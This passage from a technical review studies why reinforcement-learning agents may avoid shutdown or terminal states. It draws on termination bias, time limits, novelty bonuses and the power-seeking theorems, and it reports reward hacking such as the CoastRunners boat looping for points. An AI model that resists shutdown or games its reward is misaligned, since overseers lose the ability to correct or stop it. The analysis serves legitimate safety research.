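| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Red then blue door | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
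| Never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when the discriminator rates an action as more likely to be the expert's and negative otherwise. An agent that loops by making moves the expert would not make now receives negative rewards for them. However, Kostrikov and colleagues had already observed that this formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator easily tells the agent's actions from the expert's, and that agents then learn to end their episodes early. Ending early matters most in tasks like walking, where the agent has to stay upright, and the grid worlds included no such task.

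The bias can also differ between implementations of the same algorithm. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests in which an agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL, the best-known adversarial method, matched the expert when the rewards were positive but did worse than random behaviour when they were negative. A third had the opposite bias and ended episodes early even when it should have kept going.

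More recent methods calculate the value of the ending directly. *LS-IQ* (2023) sets it to r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward the agent receives at every step in the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar calculation and found it much less stable than learning the value step by step. According to *LS-IQ*, the method it improves on penalised bad endings too little, so the agent trained with that method did not reach the goal consistently.

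### Loops that renew their reward

A designer can create a rewarding loop by accident, even without a constant bonus. The boat-racing video game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

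DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. Without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, since the boat returns to the potential it started with, but the targets gave reward again on every lap.

A bonus for finishing would help only if it exceeded the discounted value of circling for ever. If the three targets together paid 3 points once every ten steps, that value would be about 31 at γ = 0.99 and about 301 at γ = 0.999, and it would grow without limit as γ approached 1. The boat is better evidence that renewable reward attracts an agent than that an agent avoids endings as such, because OpenAI found that circling scored more than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

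A designer can avoid making the agent choose between finishing and continuing by restarting the task each time it finishes and giving it a bonus. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) analyses this design for robots that minimise cost. With no terminal state, the best policy is to enter the cycle with the lowest average cost per step and stay in it. The paper derives the exact condition on the bonus under which the best plan for a single run is also best for endless repetition.

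A small example shows why the bonus can be too low or too high. Suppose one route to the goal takes four steps with a total penalty of 4, while another takes two steps with a total penalty of 6. For a single run, the longer route is better because its penalty is smaller. With a bonus of 7 per completed run, it is still better, with an average gain of 0.75 per step against 0.5. With a bonus of 10, the shorter route is better, with an average gain of 2 per step against 1.5, because the robot can collect the bonus more often. With a bonus of 3, the longer route loses an average of 0.25 per step, so a robot that could idle and lose only 0.1 per step would never go to the goal.

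### Time limits

Most training episodes also end after a fixed number of steps, even if nothing has happened that would end the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish time limits that are part of the task, as in a timed game, from those that are a convenience to let the agent start again from a different situation. The learning algorithm should treat the two differently.

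Many algorithms learn the value of a state by bootstrapping. After each step, they move their estimate for the old state towards r + γv, where r is the reward and v is their current estimate for the new state. No reward follows a true ending, so the target there is just r. If an algorithm also uses r alone at a time-out, it learns as if the agent would collect nothing afterwards.

The charging pad example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the pad gives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so staying there forever is worth 100. An agent that doesn't observe the time step, and spends whole episodes of T steps on the pad, times out on one step in T. If the algorithm treats time-outs as true endings, the learned value satisfies v = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)v, which gives about 75 for 300-step episodes and about 34 for 50-step episodes. If the algorithm bootstraps at time-outs, the estimate is 100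 for any T. If OFF gives a one-time reward worth 80, an agent trained on 300-step episodes would therefore shut down if the algorithm treated time-outs as endings, and stay on the pad if it bootstrapped.

When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. In one of their examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 on entry and -1 at every step after that. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last step, because the episode ends before the trap gives any negative reward. An agent that isn't given the remaining time can't learn this policy, and its best option is never to jump.

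Similar behaviour appeared in Hopper. With episodes of 300 steps, an agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, though it would have fallen had the run continued. An agent trained without discounting that did not know the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus. When the researchers treated the limit as a training convenience and bootstrapped at time-outs, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

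Pardo and colleagues extend the rule to any early stop that is not part of the task, such as the emergency stops in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. Even with this rule, any penalty for a stop still gives the agent a reason to avoid it. That paper tested a method that gives −1 for each stop and 0 for everything else, which makes landing a simulated spacecraft no better than hovering. In several tests, the lander stayed away from the ground. The method succeeded in 62% of runs when the supervisor reacted immediately and in 1% when the reaction came 32 steps late. A version that also kept the policy close to one with some knowledge of the task succeeded in 99% of runs in both conditions.

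## Does exploration keep an agent away from terminal states?

Situations an agent has not yet seen can also give it a reason to keep running. In reinforcement learning, "exploration" can mean that an agent takes random actions while it learns, that its designers add a bonus for unfamiliar or unpredictable situations, or that it plans under uncertainty and gathers information to improve its later choices.

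Random actions make an agent more likely to end up in a terminal state. Exploration bonuses and the value of information usually favour continuing, because an agent in a terminal state makes no new observations and has no later choices that information could improve.

### Random actions

The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The random choice doesn't favor continuing over stopping. Suppose the patrol robot has a stop action at L3 and has learned to keep going, and ε is 0.1. A random choice between two actions is "stop" half the time, so the robot has a 5% chance of shutting down on each lap and lasts 20 laps on average. Shutting down does little harm in episodic training, where a new episode follows, but it ends the learning in a single unbroken run.

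Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated this problem in an arena of four rooms with a food source in each. Every step used one unit of energy, and an agent with no energy left could not move. An agent that moved at random died before visiting much of the arena.

### How a novelty bonus fades

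Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the reward of an agent with an exploration bonus as

$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

where $e_t$ is the ordinary reward from the task and $i_t$ is the bonus. If the states can be counted, two common choices for the bonus are

$$i_t = \frac{1}{n(s)} \quad \text{or} \quad i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. The first visit earns 1 under both formulas. The hundredth earns 0.01 under the first and 0.1 under the second.

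The discounted visit count therefore no longer determines what a state is worth, because each visit earns less than the one before. For the patrol robot at γ = 0.99, with no earlier visits to any state, the 1/n bonus compares with a fixed reward of 1 as follows:

| Where the robot goes | Return from a fixed reward of 1 | Return from the 1/n bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OFF, paying on entry only | 1 | 1 |
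| OFF, paying at every step | 100 | 4.7 |
| The square route | 100 | 13.3 |
| An endless route that never repeats a state | 100 | 100 |

If OFF gives reward only on entry, the square route is 100 times better than OFF without the bonus and 13 times better with it. With the bonus, the endless supply of new states is far better than either the square route or OFF.

A novelty bonus favours reaching many unvisited states, which can conflict with the incentive to return to one state for repeated reward. Suppose a robot can either idle on a familiar charging pad for a reward of 0.3 per step or enter a one-way corridor of 50 unvisited rooms that ends in OFF, with a bonus of 1 per room. At γ = 0.99, the pad is worth 30 and the corridor 39.5, so the robot should enter the corridor even though it leads to shutdown. If training then restarts the robot, each room earns half as much on a second trip,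 so the corridor is worth 19.7 and the pad is better.

Counting doesn't work in video games, where almost every screen differs slightly from the last. Burda and colleagues use a neural network's prediction error instead. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen, and its squared error is the bonus. The error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more screens like them.

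### Agents trained on curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents without any task reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents instead received a curiosity bonus for failing to predict what would happen after each action.

They also removed the signal that an episode had ended. With that signal, a survival bonus alone is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks. Without it, game over was an ordinary transition back to the start of the game, and the agent went on collecting bonuses.

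The agents still learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned the agents to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the brick patterns grew more complicated the longer a run lasted, and losing the last life reset the bricks to their original pattern.

The curious agents outscored an agent acting at random in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the screens were encoded. In Super Mario Bros. an agent discovered 11 levels. When a single agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a blog post about this research, adds that an agent playing Pong against the computer tried to prolong the game rather than win it. But in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do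 worse than random play.

In these experiments, death returned the agent to a familiar place, where it carried on, so death was not terminal in the way a permanent shutdown is. The agents avoided death because the restart offered little novelty. By the same reasoning, a game that restarted on an unseen level would make dying attractive. A permanent shutdown has no restart, so the agent earns no bonuses after it, which gives a curious agent a stronger reason to avoid shutdown than these agents had to avoid death.

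### Should the bonus survive game over?

In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues let the exploration bonus carry over from one episode to the next but cut off the game score at game over. They give the example of a player, Alice, considering a difficult jump towards what may be a secret room. If her return after game over is treated as exactly zero, she may be too cautious to try. But if she fails, she really loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar part of the game.

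Suppose the jump succeeds one time in five, the secret room is worth 40, and playing safe is worth 10. If game over ends everything, the jump is worth 8, so Alice should play safe. If she can get back to the same spot in 50 steps and try again, the jump is worth about 15.5 at γ = 0.99, so she should try it. An agent therefore has more reason to stay alive, and less reason to take risks, if its bonus stops at game over than if the bonus continues past it.

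The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles. Agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms when the bonus carried over. In the best setting, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. When the researchers added the game score to the reward, agents still explored more rooms when the bonus carried over, but their average score was about the same.

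The score itself could not safely carry over, because an agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately lose, and repeat this endlessly. OpenAI reports that a bug once made the score carry over. The researchers noticed only because the agent's value estimates rose and fell in a suspiciously regular pattern.

The full method produced these average final scores on six games in which rewards are hard to find:

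| Game | Random network distillation | Bonus for failing to predict the next screen | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. One run found all 24, completed the level and scored 17,500.

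The score of 400 comes from a bonus that failed to fade. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so an agent standing near a doorway could never predict which room it would be in next. It went back and forth between two rooms, collecting a bonus for its prediction errors each time. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent can't stop watching random static on a screen. A bonus that never fades can hold an agent in a loop, like the repeated rewards in the earlier sections. Random network distillation avoids this trap because the current screen fully determines the numbers it predicts.

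But the agents did not avoid danger. Once they had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with hazards, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the agent's experience. The exploration bonus also spiked when the agent lost a life.

### Rewarding an agent for having options

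The agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues have a stronger preference for survival, because their reward doesn't fade with experience. It consists of the entropy of the agent's future actions and states. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possibilities, and it is zero when there is only one. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\right)\right]$$

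where $H(A \mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the next action, $H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the entropy of the next state, and α and β set their weights. An absorbing state allows one action with one result, so its value is zero. The paper calls the resulting avoidance of such states an implicit "survival instinct". In the four-room arena, this agent stored up energy and used it to visit all the rooms, but headed almost straight for food when it ran low. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one food source most of the time.

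With α = 1 and β = 0, a robot free to move in four directions at every step would have a value of about 139 at γ = 0.99. The patrol robot's square route has a value of zero because the robot has no choices to make once it sets off, so at START it would pick "go" or "stop" with equal probability. Recurrent states make this agent avoid shutdown only if some of them offer a choice of actions.

The preference also depends on how the entropy enters the reward. A common alternative subtracts a measure of how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this version gives no preference for states with more actions. With β = 0, the highest value an agent can achieve from any state is zero, which is also the value of an absorbing state, so shutdown is no longer worse than any other outcome.

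*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the maximum occupancy principle to agents that can't fully observe their situation. These agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about the hidden state.

### The value of finding out first

An agent that can plan doesn't need an exploration bonus to explore. Information is useful to a planner when it could change a later decision, and this can give the agent a reason to delay shutdown.

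Suppose OFF gives a one-time reward of 5, and the robot doesn't know whether the corners of its route give 1 each or nothing. It will find out on reaching L1, where it can still stop. If p is the probability that the corners pay, then at γ = 0.99 going to look is worth

$$100p + 4.95(1-p)$$

This is more than 5 whenever p is above about 0.05%, or one chance in 1,900. If the robot couldn't stop at L1, p would have to be above 5%. A small chance of finding something good is enough when the robot can stop at L1, because it loses little by postponing shutdown and can't reverse shutdown once it happens.

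The incentive lasts only while the agent is uncertain. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with γ = 0.9 and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives either 0 forever, or 0 up to some unknown time and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875 (on a scale where a constant reward of 1/2 has a value of 0.5), so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% confident that the action will never give a reward. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop exploring permanently.

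If exploring L1 might wreck the robot, the planner also has to weigh that risk against the value of the information, and it may do better to stay where it is or shut down.

### An agent that tries everything

Some agents have to keep exploring because their designers want them to be "asymptotically optimal". This means that, in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated if its true environment offers no way to keep its reward close to the maximum forever.

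The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action again and again, including those that could destroy it. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but there one more try would bring maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would miss the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

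If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% after 1,000. If the agent never stops trying, it is certain to be destroyed unless it loses the opportunity to make more attempts, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They compare such an agent to a patient in a psychiatric hospital who isn't allowed to have pens.

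The theorem holds for any event, not only destruction. An asymptotically optimal agent with an off switch will eventually press it, unless the opportunity disappears. But the same is true of permanently breaking the switch. Either event could rule out the other, and the theorem doesn't determine which comes first.

Cohen and colleagues tested three such agents in a small grid world where some squares were traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. All three explored until they fell into a trap. A fourth agent, Mentee, left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. The mentor chose about 7% of Mentee's steps, and Mentee outperformed both the other agents and the mentor. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it could still enter a trap by mistake while pursuing reward.

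The result doesn't cover AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, which is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI may stop exploring when the risk seems too high, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable.

### Why learning guarantees assume a way back

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why irreversible states are a problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. It can't go back afterwards, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

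Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error. Some results assume that every state is reachable from every other, which is false if there is a permanent OFF state. Others assume that someone periodically resets the agent. Then a mistake that takes 50 steps to undo hardly matters over a million steps, so an algorithm can try everything without losing much reward.

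Asymptotic optimality instead judges the agent only by what is still possible after its mistakes. An agent that has shut down therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from OFF.

Instead of making these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor. The agent asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The researchers prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become increasingly rare, even though some errors are permanent and nobody resets the agent. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), proved only that the agent would avoid catastrophe. A mentor can also show the agent when to shut down, which the agent could not learn by shutting itself down.

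### What an agent can learn about its own shutdown

A shutdown state that the agent has never entered keeps its full novelty bonus while other states become familiar, so OFF can become the most novel state left. Suppose the patrol robot can stop on any lap, correctly predicts a bonus of 1 for entering OFF, and receives no reward besides novelty bonuses. Each further lap earns a little more from the corners but delays the bonus for OFF. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value of that bonus by 0.01, and the 1/n bonus at each corner falls to that level on lap 100. The robot should then shut down. A fixed reward of more than 0.01 at each corner would keep it running.

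This requires an agent that knows about OFF before going there. The agents in the curiosity experiments received a bonus only on arrival, and training then made the actions that led to the bonus more likely. In episodic training, such an agent could enter OFF by chance, collect the bonus and return in later episodes until the bonus faded. If the first shutdown is permanent, the agent takes no further actions, so the bonus can't change its behaviour.

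An agent that learns within a single life also gets a biased sample because, like AIXI, it never observes its own death. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that a 10% risk of death at each step is as likely as no risk. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only 11%, even if that hypothesis is true.

The bias applies only to risks that the agent has taken. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay on safe ground or jump off a cliff. If it never jumps, it gets no evidence about the cliff and can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Similarly, an agent that never presses "stop" keeps whatever belief about shutdown it started with.

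### Exploration in language-model agents

Language models that act as agents often explore too little. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, asked models to explore three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured the share of listed places, objects and possible actions they discovered. The smaller open models often stopped early or repeated themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 49.3%, and the small open model Qwen3-4B 28.5%.

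Training for task success alone made exploration worse. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell to 18.8%, and that of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. In a simulated science laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 63 steps before this training and 7 afterwards. According to *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), the likely reason is that developers usually optimise these agents to finish a task in as few interactions as possible. That favours ending a run early. These results don't measure whether a model would avoid shutdown, because ending an exploration session is not the same as being switched off.

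Ye and colleagues then alternated task training with training that rewarded coverage. Qwen3-4B's average task success was 73.9% with task training alone, 77.2% with alternating training, and 79.5% when it could also explore before starting. The coverage reward counts each discovery once and can't exceed 1 in a session, so a model that has found everything on the list gains nothing by continuing.

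## Do most reward functions favour staying active over shutting down?

Alive bonuses and novelty bonuses favour long runs because of how designers set them. Turner and colleagues study the more general case where we know nothing about an agent's reward function. They compare the possible ways of assigning rewards to states and prove that, in many environments, more of them favour staying active than favour shutting down.

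The OFF state leads back to itself in the model, so the proof doesn't depend on repeated visits. Shutdown is at a disadvantage only because it is a single long-term option, while an active agent can often choose among several.

### Where an agent can end up

Turner and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small environment of eight states, relabelled here:

```
      A1 <---> A2                    B1 <---> B2
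        ^      ^                       ^      ^
         \    /                         \    /
       left hall <----- START -----> right hall
                          |
                          v
                         OFF
```

The agent at START can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down, and it can't undo this choice. It can stay for ever in OFF, A1, B1 or B2, which makes these four states 1-cycles. It can't stay in A2, but it can alternate between A2 and A1.

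Let $\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$ be the list of discounted visit counts for policy π starting from state $s$. The set of recurrent state distributions (lists of long-run shares of time) available from $s$ is

$$\mathrm{RSD}(s) = \left\{\lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) \;:\; \pi \text{ is a policy}\right\}$$

The distribution $\mathbf{e}_x$ is the one in which the agent spends all its time in state $x$. From START, the agent can choose among six distributions: $\mathbf{e}_{OFF}$, $\mathbf{e}_{A1}$, $\mathbf{e}_{B1}$, $\mathbf{e}_{B2}$, an even split between A1 and A2, and an even split between B1 and B2. The last is never the single best choice, because staying in the better of B1 and B2 is at least as good. START and the two halls have zero share in every distribution because the agent passes through them at most once.

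The average reward per step is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the long-run share of time the agent spends in that state. An average-optimal policy makes this average as high as possible from every starting state. Rewards that the agent collects only on the way to the recurrent states don't affect the average.

### Counting the assignments

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its values among the states. For example, if a reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other seven, its orbit has eight members, one for each state that could receive the 1. If OFF receives it, the agent should shut down. If A1, A2, B1 or B2 receives it, the agent should enter the room that contains that state. If START or a hall receives it, every choice has a long-run average reward of zero. One member therefore favours shutdown, four favour staying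 active and three are indifferent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a more complex example in which the reward is 3 for OFF, 2 for A1 and A2, 1 for B1 and B2, and 0 elsewhere. An agent with this reward function should shut down. But the same eight values can be assigned to the eight states in 1,680 different ways, and OFF alone has the highest average reward in only 321 of them, or 19%.

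Corollary 6.14 turns this pattern into a general result. Let $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D, \text{average})$ be the probability that a reward function drawn from the probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ makes some member of $D$ average-optimal. If the agent can end up in the 1-cycle $x$ and in at least one other 1-cycle, then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathrm{RSD}(s) \setminus \{\mathbf{e}_x\}, \text{average}\big) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}\big(\{\mathbf{e}_x\}, \text{average}\big)$$

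The symbol $\geq_{\text{most}}$ means that, in every orbit, the left side is strictly larger at least as often as the right side. The orbit of $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the distributions that result from reordering the states. A known reward function counts as a distribution with all its probability on that function, so the result also covers individual reward functions. If there is a third 1-cycle, the reverse statement is false, so in at least some orbits the comparison goes against $x$ more often than it favours $x$.

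The proof takes any reward function that makes OFF strictly the best place to end up and swaps the rewards of OFF and B1. B1 then has the value that OFF had, and OFF has a lower one, so staying in B1 beats shutting down. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours staying active. Unlike Krakovna and Kramar's swap, this one works for rewards of any sign and a self-looping OFF, but it requires another state where the agent can stay for ever.

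Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of options, $D$ and $D'$. It requires an exchange of states that turns every member of $D'$ into a member of $D$, with exactly the same shares of time. The exchange has to consist of swaps between pairs of states. Apart from distributions that are never the single best choice, all the remaining options must also have no states in common with either set. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D, \text{average}) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D', \text{average})$$

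In the small environment, swapping A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 turns both of the left room's distributions into distributions of the right room. In the right room, the agent can also stay in B2, an option with no counterpart in the left room. More assignments therefore favour going right than going left.

### Options and visits

Having many recurrent states is not enough for the corollary to apply. The patrol robot's four corners are all recurrent, but in the long run it can only stay in OFF or keep repeating the whole route, spending a quarter of its time at each corner. OFF is therefore its only 1-cycle, and the corollary requires a second.

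The count can then favour either going or stopping. Suppose one of the robot's six states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Of the six possible assignments, four favour going, one favours stopping and one is a tie. If instead one state has a reward of 0 and the rest have 1, four assignments favour stopping and one favours going. For example, when the 0 is at a corner, the route averages 0.75 and OFF gives 1, so the robot should stop. Adding a hundred corners would not create a tendency to keep going, because the route would still be a single option.

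If the robot can wait at any corner, it has four places to stay besides OFF. When every state has a different reward, OFF has the highest reward of the five in one fifth of the possible ways to assign those rewards. With 99 places to stay besides OFF, that share would fall to one hundredth.

### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its score. Pac-Man will soon die if he goes left, but if he goes right he can still reach thousands of recurrent state distributions. More reward functions therefore favour going right than going left.

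Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce the game to three terminal states: death by ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Three values, 10, 5 and 0, fit these outcomes in six ways:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
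| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two assignments, those in which the ghost is best, favour immediate death, and the other four favour survival. Each of the first two can be changed into two of the four, one by swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's and one by swapping it with the apple's, and the two resulting pairs don't overlap.

The count is the same for an agent that always picks the worst outcome, since it would choose the ghost only in the two assignments that give the ghost a value of 0. The result depends on the fact that reordering the values can change which outcome the agent chooses, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability.

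To define it, let θ stand for the settings of a decision procedure, such as a reward function, and let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure selects an outcome in the set $A$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ with factor $n$ if there are $n$ reorderings that meet three conditions. Each one switches the preference from $A$ to $B$ whenever the original settings favoured $A$. Each one produces settings that are allowed. And no two results coincide, even when they start from different settings. Theorem 3.6 then says that, within every orbit,

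$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\geq\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(A \mid \theta') > p(B \mid \theta')\}$$

Therefore, at most one member in $n + 1$ can favour $A$. For the ghost and the two fruits, $n$ is 2 and the count is four to two against $A$. Turner and colleagues had proved only the case $n = 1$, which guarantees that at most half the members favour $A$, and had asked whether more reorderings would guarantee a stronger tendency.

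A procedure doesn't have to be sensible to be retargetable. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost, the one fatal outcome of three, only if the number is 1. Another ignores its settings and chooses among the three outcomes at random, so it survives two times in three. Their example of a procedure that is not retargetable always picks the ghost. The theorem doesn't apply to that procedure, and for the same reason it wouldn't apply to an agent that shut down on request whatever else its designers changed.

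Another example is the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can go left, right, up or down, or jump. A procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable from "down" to the other four actions with a factor of 4, so at most a fifth of the reward functions in each orbit make it go down first.

For learned behaviour, retargetability is a property of the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful method must be able to train agents for many tasks. If so, the result would also apply to agents that are far from optimal. But it is still a count of settings, and does not show which ones designers are likely to use or which goals training is likely to produce.

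Turner later became much more critical of the original theorems and, in a 2023 note on a post that explained them, called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's reasons were that real policies are not optimal and that a reward function is a signal that training uses to adjust the policy rather than a goal.

### What changes with discounting

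The corollary concerns long-run average reward, which doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to settle. With discounting, that time can make a large difference. In the eight-state environment, the agent can reach OFF in one step, but it must pass through a hall before it can settle in a room.

Suppose the eight rewards are −1, −10, −100 and so on, each ten times worse than the last. OFF has the best average reward of any place to end up in 25% of the assignments. At γ = 0.5, shutting down is the best of the three first moves in 48% of them, more often than entering either room is. With this γ, the hall's reward counts for as much as all later rewards combined, so an agent that enters a room does well only if neither the hall nor the place where it settles has a very bad reward.

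Proposition 6.9, a companion theorem from Turner and colleagues, holds at every discount factor γ, but only when the possible visits after one action include an exact copy of those after the other, with the same timing. The right room contains such a copy of the left room, but neither room contains a copy of OFF, because the agent cannot stay in any hall. The theorem therefore does not support the conclusion Thorstad draws from it, that shutdown is the least favoured of the three moves in this environment at any γ.

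### Shutting down later

An agent that tends to avoid one terminal state may still head for another. In the Pac-Man example, the cherry and the apple are terminal states too. In the full game, Turner and colleagues let the "game over" state show the final position of everything on the screen, so there are many different "game over" states. An agent that avoids the nearest ghost may just die somewhere else later.

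This matters if an agent can arrange its surroundings before it shuts down. If the patrol robot can wait at any corner or switch itself off there, and the reward depends on where it switches off, it can end up in nine states: waiting at one of four corners, off at one of four corners, or off at the dock. When each state has a different reward, switching off at the dock is best in one-ninth of the possible reward assignments, while being off somewhere is best in five-ninths. This count predicts that the robot will delay shutting down but also, by a small margin, that it will eventually shut down.

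In an online discussion of the theorems, a critic raised another difficulty, using the example of a car in a one-way street with five places. The car can wait at any of the first four or drive on to the next, and the fifth is shutdown. Across all the ways of assigning five different rewards to the places, driving on is best in 4/5 of cases from the first place, 3/4 from the second and 2/3 from the third. So from each of these places, most reward functions favour moving towards shutdown. Turner replied that most still favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown. This is correct, because from the first place shutdown is the best destination in only 1/5 of cases. The corollary describes only where agents end up, not which way they move at each step.

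Turner and colleagues point out that a robot that tends not to idle in one spot for ever may still pass through it. The robot can't pass through a terminal state such as shutdown, so if it would rather end up elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown completely.

### The random ghost

The theorems allow for random transitions, but the symmetry they require is hard to find in a random environment. The same critic illustrated this with a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random.

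If Pac-Man dies at once, the game ends in one particular state with certainty. If he survives, every policy spreads its probability over several final states, because the final state includes the positions of the ghosts. Reordering the states can't turn a single certain outcome into several possible ones, so neither Corollary 6.14 nor Theorem 6.13 applies. Even if immediate death were not certain, the probabilities would have to match exactly for either result to apply. If one action killed Pac-Man with probability 0.7515746, for example, the other action would need an outcome with that same probability.

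According to the critic, the theorems cover the real game only because of a design quirk. The ghosts move at random only when frightened, and frightened ghosts can't kill.

Turner called a version of this objection pedantic and referred to an informal argument that environments with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. In this sketch, if rewards are spread uniformly over a range, a small change in the available visits should only slightly change how often each action is best. The paper says that irregular randomness can make the requirement hard to satisfy, and leaves "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

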